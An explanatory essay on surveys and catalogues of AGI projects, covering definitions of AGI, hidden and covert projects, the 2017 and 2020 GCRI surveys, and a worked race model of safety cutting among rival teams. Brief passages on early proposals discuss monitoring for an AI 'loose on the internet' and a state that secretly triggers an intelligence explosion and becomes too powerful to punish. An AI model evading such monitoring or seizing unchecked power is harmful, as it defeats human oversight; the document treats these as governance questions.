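# Surveys and Catalogues of AGI Projects, and What They Miss

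## What counts as an AGI project, and how one can be hidden

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains. Narrow AI does one kind of task. An example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and could do almost nothing else. For decades AGI was a distant goal for a fairly small group of researchers, but several of the best-funded companies in the world now say they aim to build it.

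Since the 2000s, researchers have tried to keep track of who is building AGI. The earliest lists compared technical designs. In 2017 and 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, tried to count every project. Later catalogues list trained models, and the newest ones cover chips and the data centres that house them. All of them rely on what developers publish or cannot easily conceal, so their value depends on what the compiler counts as an AGI project and how much work happens out of public view.

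### A boundary made of words

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) distinguishes AGI from human-level AI, whose intelligence is comparable to a person's, and from superintelligence, whose intelligence significantly exceeds a person's. A system could in principle be general without being very intelligent, though most writers assume that AGI would be highly capable.

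Many people explain AGI as "human-level intelligence", which is a poor standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that humans differ greatly in education, culture and access to tools, and that nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to combine the scores. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the literature contains dozens of related but not equivalent definitions, so the same system can count as AGI under one and not under another. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. Commercial interest adds to the confusion. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from the companies that build the models, and that each company's definition tends to follow the strengths of its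 own best system.

An AGI project is an organised effort whose members say they are building AGI, or are building something they regard as AGI. This definition relies heavily on what people say about themselves, and they may leave out AGI work or claim it when they are doing little or none. In 2020, the website of Tencent AI Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, did not mention research on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed the lab anyway, noting that Tencent had described a game-playing program as a step towards AGI. They also found dozens of efforts that were labelled AGI but showed little sign of AGI work, including a program that plays checkers, a code library for handling dates and times, and an investment platform whose website did not load.

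Anyone who compiles a catalogue has to turn this fuzzy boundary into a rule for what to include. Fitzgerald and colleagues included projects that identified as AGI, and also projects doing research to build something that people consider AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. They made an exception for deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies today's language models. A group that worked only on deep learning counted only if it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI, because there were too many such groups to examine one by one and they would have dominated the results. Oddly, this means that two laboratories could train the same kind of network on the same data, and the survey would include only the one that said it was trying to build AGI. Other catalogues use rules that depend less on how a group describes its work, such as the amount of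 computation used to train a model or the power supply of a building.

### What happens to the list if AGI has arrived

The phrase "trying to build AGI" became harder to apply in September 2026. OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). On whether Astra marked the arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model," but he made no formal declaration. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler 2026) quotes him describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noting that it no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that OpenAI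 had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but that this had not happened. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, OpenAI's preferred chip supplier, was less cautious. He declared that "AGI has arrived", according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

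The AGI Society, the field's scholarly association, responded within days with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI agent must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even near-perfect results do not by themselves prove AGI. A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. Astra is plainly very capable on any of these accounts, and most of the argument is about what "AGI" means.

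If Brockman is right, OpenAI is no longer trying to build AGI because it has succeeded, and a strict reading of the rule would remove it from the catalogue. A catalogue should probably include organisations that regard their systems as AGI as well as those still aiming for it. Inclusion would still depend on how a company chooses to describe its work. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, and if so, the catalogue would grow and shrink as the term went in and out of fashion.

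### Coverage and the lower bound

A catalogue's coverage is the share of existing projects that it lists. Suppose a catalogue lists 72 projects. If 8 others exist, its coverage is 90%; if 72 others exist, its coverage is 50%. The list looks the same in both cases, because its compiler knows only how many projects it includes, not how many exist.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active projects, which they describe as a lower bound. They used only published information and searched mainly in English, so they could not have found a project that published nothing and could easily have missed one that published only in Russian or Chinese.

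The count is a reliable lower bound only if every entry is a real AGI project. Companies that talk about AGI to attract investors but do no work on it inflate the count, and enough of them could push it above the true figure. That is a good reason to keep a separate count of efforts that only use the label, as Fitzgerald and colleagues did.

A hidden project is missing from a survey because somebody is keeping it from public view. Other projects are missing because they are obscure, and a search in another language or database would find them, or because the survey's inclusion rule was written to exclude them.

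### Four kinds of hidden project

Concealment is rarely total. Someone always knows, and who that is determines how the secret might come out.

| Kind | Who hides it | From whom | Who still knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth company | Its founders | Competitors, the press | Investors, staff, some suppliers |
| Unreleased model | A known developer | Customers, rivals, sometimes regulators | Staff, selected testers |
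| Classified programme | A state | Other states, its own public | Officials and contractors with clearance |
| Covert project | Whoever is breaking the rule | Inspectors, other parties to the agreement | As few people as possible |

A stealth company has not yet announced that it exists or what it is building. Start-ups do this routinely, usually for commercial reasons. Mindtrace, a private company in the 2020 survey, was active in 2017 but launched its website only later. Fitzgerald and colleagues found five other cases like it. They suggest deliberate secrecy as one explanation, though the companies may just have been slow to set up a public profile. Stealth can also be partial. The same survey describes Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company, as in "stealth mode" although it had a public website.

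An unreleased model is one that a known developer has trained, and may use internally, but has not offered to the public. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022 and launched in March 2023. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 on the older GPT-3.5, so for months the public was judging OpenAI by a less advanced model than the one its staff had. A developer can also reveal that a model exists without releasing it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI credited the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to formalise and verify it.

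A classified programme is a state effort whose existence or content is secret by law. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed well over 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb, and most of them did not know what they were making until August 1945. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but they acknowledged that such work might well be classified, and they excluded secret military programmes from their survey.

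A covert project hides because it would breach a law or an international agreement. The clearest precedent is again from outside AI. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large offensive weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. No treaty yet forbids building AGI, so this kind of project matters mainly to people designing future agreements. It would also be the hardest kind to find, because it has every reason to stay hidden permanently, while a stealth company eventually wants customers.

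The kinds can overlap. A state could classify a programme that also violates a treaty, or commission secret work from a well-known company.

### One organisation in three catalogues

How much a catalogue records about an organisation depends on what it counts. The 2020 survey lists OpenAI as a single project and gives it one page, the same as Omega, a small Turkish project. The entry covers OpenAI's legal form (part nonprofit, part private corporation), its country, its humanitarian goals and its active work on safety. It classes OpenAI's size as "large", the top category, which starts at roughly 50 full-time staff. The entry contains very little about what OpenAI has built.

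A database of models, such as the research institute Epoch AI's, gives each of an organisation's models its own row and date, so GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are listed separately. This shows progress over time, but only as OpenAI discloses it. An outsider compiling such a database in December 2022 would have had no row for GPT-4, which had by then existed for about four months. A compiler also has to decide whether to include a model that the public cannot use, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned rollout OpenAI abandoned over safety concerns, according to Live Science.

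A map of data centres shows OpenAI as a set of sites. According to Fried, the company trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, at its Stargate site in Texas. In 2025 it announced plans for further sites, including ones in New Mexico and Ohio. Buildings of this size are hard to hide, so a map can include a site before it has produced a model. But the map cannot show what the chips are computing, and it may attribute them to the wrong company. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 on the understanding that its own cloud service, Azure, would grow to support OpenAI's work, and a map that sorts buildings by owner would list the machines used for that work under Microsoft.

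### Who uses the lists

Forecasters use databases of models to measure how fast AI is improving and to project the trend. The dates matter most to them, and a gap of several months between training and release makes the frontier look older than it is.

Regulators want to know which organisations they have authority over. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded each project's country partly for this reason, since a national law binds only the projects under its jurisdiction. Unlike academic compilers, regulators can also require a developer to report.

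Safety researchers consider the number of competitors a risk factor. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a game-theoretic model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which danger rises with the number of projects. It also rises when the projects are close in ability, because each then gains more by skimping on precautions. An undercount would make the race look safer than it is. However, competitors in the model know about one another, and a project that nobody has heard of cannot make its rivals hurry.

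Intelligence analysts use public lists of AGI projects to look for projects missing from them. Once they know which organisations have the visible chips, electricity and specialist staff, they can look for resources that the listed projects don't account for.

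## Before 2017: lists of designs, and the first worries about secret projects

Before 2017 nobody tried to count every AGI project. The people who surveyed the field were mostly building AI systems themselves, and they wanted to know which design was likely to work. A handful of futurists and philosophers had begun to worry that a state or a few clever people might run a project in secret, where no survey would find it. Both groups tended to assume that AGI depended on a good idea rather than on a great deal of money and hardware.

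### Catalogues of designs

In the mid-2000s AGI was a fringe pursuit. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), the book that gave the field its name, that such work had kept "a very low profile" among scientists. About 40 researchers came to an AGI workshop in 2006, according to Pei Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online guide he still updates.

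Many of the systems were cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind that specify what kinds of memory it has, how it chooses its next action and how it learns. ACT-R, one of the oldest, works largely through if-then rules. When several rules fit the situation, the program uses an equation to weigh the benefit of each against the effort it takes, and applies the one with the highest value. A researcher who wants ACT-R to solve a puzzle or direct air traffic adds knowledge about that task without changing the architecture.

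Duch, Oentaryo and Pasquier (2008), in *Cognitive Architectures*, asked how useful these blueprints were for creating AGI and sorted them into three families. Symbolic systems apply rules to symbols that stand for facts, so they plan and reason well but handle perception and changing surroundings poorly. Emergent systems, such as neural networks, have the opposite strengths, and their knowledge is hard to read because it is spread through the network. Hybrids combine the two. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, added a "universalist" family, whose designers start from an algorithm that would be extremely intelligent with unlimited computing power, then try to reduce it to something that can run in practice. In 2010, Hugo de Garis, Goertzel and others published a two-part survey of "artificial brain" projects. The first part covered large brain simulations, and *A world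 survey of artificial brain projects, Part II* compared brain-inspired architectures by how closely their inner workings match neural processes.

Most of these authors did not try to be complete. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's book, covers projects chosen to help the reader follow the other chapters, and is explicitly not a comprehensive survey. Thorisson and Helgason (2012) chose systems that combined an unusually broad range of mental skills. Samsonovich (2010) instead summarised an online table of 26 architectures whose entries came from the developers themselves. John Laird, for example, described Soar, and Wang described his own reasoning system, NARS. This is a good way to get technical details right, but a project could appear only if its developers wanted it to.

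The last and broadest of these surveys, *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba, Avella Gonzalez and Tsotsos, 2016), pooled 17 sources and found 195 architectures. Soar, ACT-R and a few others appeared repeatedly, while most of the rest had only a brief mention in some online catalogue. The review then narrowed the list to 86, of which 55 were still active. Each project had to be a self-described cognitive, robotic or agent architecture and have working software with mechanisms for perception, memory, attention and learning. It also needed several peer-reviewed papers and a practical application, though the review relaxed some of these conditions for newer work.

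Kotseruba and colleagues estimated that there were around 300 architectures, at least a third of them active. If that is right, the 55 active architectures they listed made up at most 55% of the active field. They also thought that only a handful of architectures were pursuing AGI, and their list includes one system for understanding music and another for inspecting surfaces.

The same review discussed Google's DeepMind at some length, along with Facebook's AI laboratory, which had published a roadmap for building intelligent machines. Its inclusion rule left both out because deep learning was mainly solving practical problems and did not offer a unified framework for the mind. This was a fair description of deep learning in 2016 by the standards of people who studied architectures, but it meant the review left out the line of research that led to ChatGPT six years later.

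Fitzgerald and colleagues cite eleven surveys from 2007 to 2016, all on technical matters. None set out to record who owned the projects, which countries they were in or what they were doing about safety, probably because readers deciding how to build something like a memory system didn't need that information. Nobody had a system close to AGI either, so the question of who would control one must have seemed remote.

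The designs were hard to compare. Kotseruba and colleagues complained that researchers used different terms for similar things and that only a third of the architectures were open-source. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a precise, formal way to compare candidate architectures.

### One guide, kept for nineteen years

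Wang's guide is the only catalogue in this tradition that is still maintained. He last updated it in February 2026, and it still lists projects by design. He includes a project if it clearly aims at AGI, is still very active and has published plenty of technical detail. The first condition excludes IBM's quiz-playing Watson and DeepMind's AlphaGo. The second excludes older efforts such as Rodney Brooks's robot Cog. The third excludes many recent AGI projects and would exclude any secret one.

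Wang gives all large language models a single entry, ChatGPT, because he considers them similar enough at this level of description. It sits in alphabetical order between AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, and Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense facts. The single entry is defensible for Wang's purpose, which is to show that language models are only one of many routes to AGI. But it is nearly useless to anyone trying to find out who is close to building AGI, because it puts the world's best-funded AI companies in one row.

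The ChatGPT entry also fits awkwardly with Wang's own rule about publication. One of the two documents he cites for it, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, omits the model's size, architecture and training method. OpenAI was famous by then, but it still kept secret most of what a catalogue of designs would record.

### Why a small secret project seemed plausible

If AGI is mainly a problem of design, a small team might solve it, perhaps without anyone noticing. Expectations about hardware also suggested that a small team could be enough. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, wrote that desktop computers would match the neural complexity of the human brain within a decade if computing power kept doubling every 18 months. On that view, an AGI project in 2017 would need some very good programmers and equipment from an ordinary shop.

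Shulman and Armstrong (2011) contrasted AI research with nuclear weapons programmes, which need rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, both of which inspectors can look for. They argued that AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which are found everywhere.

Other approaches were expensive. Duch's online list, *Cognitive Architectures*, includes a brain simulation that ran 1.6 billion simplified neurons on about 150,000 processors of an IBM supercomputer, with backing from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Nobody could have run it at home. But brain simulation was only one approach, and a government worried about secret AGI had to worry about the cheap ones.

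The frontier systems that companies have since built are very expensive. OpenAI, for example, used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra. Although a cheap design could still exist, this means that the early writers were trying to solve a harder detection problem than governments face today.

### Proposals to watch everybody

Hughes was replying to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 had called on humanity to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Hughes agreed that the dangers were real but thought a ban was hopeless, because the same technologies would cure diseases and create wealth. He proposed international agencies with powers of surveillance, backed by economic sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. The precedents were discouraging, since the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale,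 had no inspectors, and neither Washington nor Moscow would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear sites.

AI looked even harder to monitor. Hughes thought the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" to AI research, so monitoring would have to cover the world's computer networks. He suggested linking the groups that fight computer viruses with police and cyberwarfare agencies, and having them look for "self-willed information architectures". That might catch an AI already loose on the internet, but it would do little about one on a disconnected machine or a laboratory still a year from success.

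Hughes also wanted intelligence agencies to read the scientific literature for signs of dangerous research, but he thought the main threats were secretive military programmes and groups hiding in closed regimes, neither of which would publish much. His best answer was that trade unions and campaign groups in a free country can investigate and raise the alarm, so he considered open societies a precondition for finding threats at all. This is a good argument for openness at home, but it helps little with a closed state that refuses inspectors.

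*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) asked how far the history of nuclear weapons was a guide to controlling AI. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process that begins once AI systems can do AI research and design their own successors. In their 2011 paper, Shulman and Armstrong argued that this prospect would give states more to gain from a treaty than they had with nuclear weapons, but would also make the treaty harder to enforce. States would have more to gain because an accident could kill everyone and a lead of a few months could amount to several generations of technology. Enforcement would be harder because a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become too powerful to punish, unlike one that built a nuclear bomb. Inspectors would have to catch it beforehand, which would mean "incredibly intrusive" monitoring of scientists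 and computers across every member state.

As a solution, they suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Ben Goertzel developed a similar idea in 2012 under the name "AI Nanny". He imagined an AGI somewhat smarter than people, connected to a worldwide surveillance system and instructed to block dangerous technologies, avoid increasing its own intelligence quickly, and hand over power after a fixed period. Daniel Dewey's 2015 essay on ending the risk from a very fast takeoff describes a wider range of options, including international coordination and a single project that uses AI to gain enough power to stop dangerous work elsewhere.

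An AI watchman would have to be built before it could monitor anyone, so its makers would themselves be running an unsupervised AGI project, probably in a hurry. Other states would have to trust that the system was limited in the way its makers said. A treaty avoids this but brings back the problem of inspection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour a treaty, with Washington and Beijing at its head, that would cap how much computation a developer may use to train a model. Such a cap is easier to check than the ideas a few scientists are working on.

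### Would anyone notice the leading project?

When he wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, thought that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone expected superintelligence soon. He thought that if respected scientists began to say it was near, agencies would start to monitor the relevant people, and a government might nationalise any project that showed enough progress.

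How hard this would be depends on the aim. An agency that only wanted to keep track of the leader could concentrate on a few of the best-resourced projects, but stopping all unauthorised work would mean watching many small groups and individuals, each of whom might make some progress with a personal computer or even pen and paper. Bostrom thought the people, at least, could be found, because someone capable of building AGI has usually published papers, spoken at conferences or taken a degree in a strong department, and has colleagues who do the same kind of work.

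A project designed from the beginning to be secret could pose as an ordinary software company, and only skilled reviewers reading the code would discover its real purpose. No agency has enough such reviewers to examine more than a few suspected projects. Officials might also see a breakthrough and fail to understand it, since progress in AI can come suddenly and bureaucracies are slow to recognise what specialists find obvious.

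Rivals face the same difficulty and have less power to investigate. They would probably learn of the leader's success too late to respond if the last stage of development took only days or weeks, but they would have time to notice, copy or steal the work if it took years. Much of Bostrom's argument about secrecy therefore depends on the speed of the final stage, about which nobody had good evidence in 2014.

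### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which more knowledge about rival projects often makes everyone less safe.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

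A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so skill matters more when µ is larger. Skimping on safety can raise a team's score by at most 1, which helps little when µ is 10 but may well decide the race when µ is 0.5.

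Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now carries an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were close to this level of ignorance in 2013, when they knew their staff and budgets but had little idea how hard AI would be.

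If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams are more cautious. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak.

If everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up must cut its own to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up is better off overtaking only when s is above Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety level to that point without being overtaken. The leader therefore takes full precautions when the gap is large and very few when a rival is close behind.

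### Two teams, worked through

Take two teams with the greatest enmity, e = 1, and capabilities between 0 and 2. If they know nothing, each chooses s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk of disaster.

Suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6. Their scores are also 0.8 and 0.6, so the stronger team wins, with a 20% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that the gap is 0.4 and cuts its safety to 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster to 60%.

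Public information can also help. If the weaker team's capability is 0.3 instead, a leader that knows only its own capability still runs a 20% risk, because it can't tell that it is far ahead. With public information, it sees the gap of 1.3, takes full precautions and runs no risk.

On average across all possible pairs of teams, close races raise the chance of disaster more than lopsided races lower it. The table gives the overall chance of disaster for these values of e and µ, with two teams and five.

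| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The zero risk depends on the numbers chosen. If capabilities ran only from 0 to 1, two ignorant teams would face a 50% risk. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to gamble.

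Every team in the model knows how many rivals it has, so the model contains no secret project, but one is easy to add. In the earlier two-team case, e = 1, µ = 2 and nobody knows any team's capabilities. If a third team joins and all three know about one another, each sets its safety at two-thirds and the risk is 33%. If the third team is hidden, the other two still take full precautions, and the hidden team does best by cutting its safety to about 0.84. It then wins a little over 40% of the time, and the overall risk is about 7%.

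If there are only two teams but both believe there is a third, each cuts its safety to two-thirds and the risk is 33%. In this version of the model, a false rumour of a secret project does more damage than a real secret project.

### Does the result hold up?

Armstrong and colleagues note that even in the original model, when enmity is low and skill matters little, the risk can be lower if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own. With two teams and both e and µ set at 0.5, the risk is 67% in the first case and 78% in the second. It is lowest, at 50%, when teams don't know even their own capability, but this is hardly a practical policy because a laboratory can't be kept from knowing how capable it is.

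The model also leaves nothing to chance once the scores are known, so the slightest lead guarantees victory. About a decade later, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied a similar race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, but in their model a lead only raises the odds of winning. They found the same two opposing effects as in the worked example: teams race harder when they discover they are close, and can relax when they discover a wide gap. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is, so knowing about rivals raises the danger in some races but not all.

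The case for openness rests mostly on things the model omits. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and that teams which trust each other might agree to abandon the equilibrium. Nobody can make such an agreement with a project they have never heard of, and Hughes would add that regulators and the public can't object to it either. But openness can also give away the leader's methods and so narrow the gap with followers, and narrow gaps make the public case dangerous. Bostrom later made roughly this distinction in an essay on openness in AI. He worried that sharing code and science would tighten the race, but was much more favourable to sharing safety techniques and being open about goals.

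That distinction seems right, and it matters for anyone making a catalogue. The model's warning applies much more to a ranking of capabilities, which shows each laboratory exactly how close its rivals are, than to a list of which projects exist, what their goals are and how careful they are. Most of what the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute set out to record in 2017 belongs in such a list. The institute's concerns included the number of competitors and whether their goals were compatible.

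## 2017 and 2020: two attempts to count every AGI project

By 2017 researchers had written a lot about the dangers of a race to build AGI, but they knew little about who was racing. Seth Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), complained in de Neufville's *November Newsletter* that work on AGI risk had been "largely disconnected" from what developers were doing. He had just spent several months trying to fix this. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 active projects in 30 countries. In 2020 he repeated the survey with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, and they found 72 projects in 37 countries.

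Both surveys record the same seven things about each project: its type of institution, whether it publishes its code, its military links, its country, its goals, its attention to safety and its size. Each bears on an existing argument about risk or policy. For example, the surveys count the projects, compare their goals and estimate how unequal they are because of the race model. The question about code reflects Bostrom's worries about openness and the opposing view of Goertzel, who wants AGI to be open-source because he distrusts large corporations.

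### Finding the projects

Baum began with what AGI researchers had written about themselves. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2017 survey lists eleven technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar, drew on what he already knew, and followed up references he found. Most of these sources are academic, so the search was more likely to find professors than start-ups.

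In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues updated the searches of the journal and the proceedings and added three sources. They searched Crunchbase, a directory of companies and their investors, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They also followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They did most of the work between June and September.

Of the 72 projects, 33 had appeared in the 2017 survey and 39 were new to the list. The new channels supplied 26 of the additions, with 14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from readers. The other 13 came from the old methods, which alone would have produced a list of 46 projects, one more than in 2017.

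### Deciding which were active

A project counted as active in 2020 if it had shown some visible activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a research paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The activity did not have to show progress on AGI, because a project might reasonably keep its research private while updating its website.

This test is generous, since a project that disbanded in 2019 still counts as active in 2020. The list even includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber had already closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 72 are more accurately described as projects active at some point in a three-year window than as projects active on a particular day. For the 2017 figures, the window is 2015 to 2017.

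The 2020 survey inferred dates from the content of a project's website as well as the site's age. If the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, showed that a site launched in 2018, but the site gave 2016 as the project's founding year, the project was counted in the periods covered by both surveys.

### Sorting what turned up

The searches produced far more than 72 candidates. Fitzgerald and colleagues put each of them into one of five groups:

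- **Active projects.** These are the 72 that were working towards AGI at some point from 2018 to 2020.
- **Inactive projects.** These had been active from 2015 to 2017 but had since stopped, and the authors had new information about them to record.
- **Other notable projects.** This group has 69 entries. Forty had stopped work, 29 were not AGI and 15 were not research and development, with some entries failing on more than one ground.
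- **Other projects.** These 39 appeared to be AGI projects in name only.
- **Discards.** The authors judged these not worth listing.

The third group shows where Fitzgerald and colleagues drew the line. It includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studied how to make AGI safe but were not building it. Google Brain is also in this group because it concentrated on narrow AI, though it had done some AGI work with DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not try to make the group complete, so its size is not meaningful.

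### One project through the coding

In the next step, which social scientists call "coding", a researcher reads text about each project and assigns the project to categories that can be counted. One example is Soar, the cognitive architecture project led by John Laird at the University of Michigan.

The first attribute is the type of institution, which can be academic, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation (one that sells shares to the public) or none. A project could have two types if both partners had a formal role. Soar is classed as both academic and private corporation because it has a spin-off company, SoarTech.

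A project is marked "yes" for open-source code if anyone can download some of its AGI code, "restricted" if the developers supply it on request, and "no" otherwise. Soar is marked "yes" because its code is on GitHub.

Soar also gets a "yes" for military links, since SoarTech lists research laboratories of the US Army, Navy and Air Force among its customers. The category is very broad and includes military funding for basic research and collaborations that had nothing to do with AGI. A project got a "no" only if there was a definite statement that it did not work with militaries, and the remaining projects were listed as "unspecified".

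Each project has one lead country, where its managers are, and may have partner countries. Soar's lead country is the United States. Its partners are Israel and the United Kingdom, through institutions such as Bar-Ilan University and the University of Portsmouth.

The fifth attribute is what the project hopes to achieve with AGI. "Humanitarian" projects want to benefit humanity, and "intellectualist" ones pursue AGI as a scientific achievement or a tool for gaining knowledge. "Transhumanist" projects want to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. The remaining options are profit, ecosystems, and animal welfare, and a project could have several goals. Soar's website describes an attempt to approximate "complete rationality", so Soar is classified as intellectualist. SoarTech sells its products, but Soar's entry does not list profit because only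 explicitly stated goals counted.

On safety, a project is "active" if it has dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, "moderate" if it acknowledges the problem without working on it, and "dismissive" if it argues that the worries are mistaken. Soar is "unspecified" because too little information was found to classify it.

The 2020 survey's size ratings run from small (about five full-time staff or fewer) to large (about 50 or more), with boundaries in between at roughly 15 and 30. The ratings also take into account part-time staff, funding, publications and achievements. Soar is rated medium, one step lower than in the 2017 survey, but Baum estimated sizes in 2017 without fixed ranges.

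The finished entry describes an American university project with an affiliated company, military customers, open-source code and no known position on safety. The appendix lets readers dispute each judgement by giving the evidence for it, usually with a link.

### What they found

Comparing 45 with 72 would be misleading because the search methods had changed. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore worked out which of the newly found projects had already existed in 2017. The table below gives the original 45, the revised 2017 list and the 2020 list, all coded under the 2020 rules.

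| | 2017, original list | 2017, revised list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries involved | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| At least partly in private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At least partly in academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Some AGI code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Identifiable military links | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Humanitarian goals | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist goals | 23 | 28 | 26 |
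| Profit as a stated goal | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Small or small-medium | 25 | 49 | 53 |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Most of the apparent growth disappears in the middle column. Thirteen projects stopped and 15 started between the two dates, a net gain of two. The true gain was probably a little larger, because the revised 2017 list includes six projects that nobody could have found at the time, and the 2020 list cannot include any that were similarly hidden in 2020.

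The same goes for the shift from universities to companies. The original list had nearly twice as many academic projects as private companies, but on the revised list companies were already well ahead in 2017. Some of the shift was real, since companies gained seven projects after 2017 and universities lost six. Universities lost projects mainly because the leaders moved on. Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee left for industry, for instance, and Stuart Shapiro of the State University of New York at Buffalo retired.

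The United States led 32 of the 72 projects, 13 of them from California. China led five, the United Kingdom four, and Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland three each. In 2017, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had reported six projects based in China, all small. One of these was Goertzel's SingularityNET, which the 2020 survey listed under the Netherlands instead.

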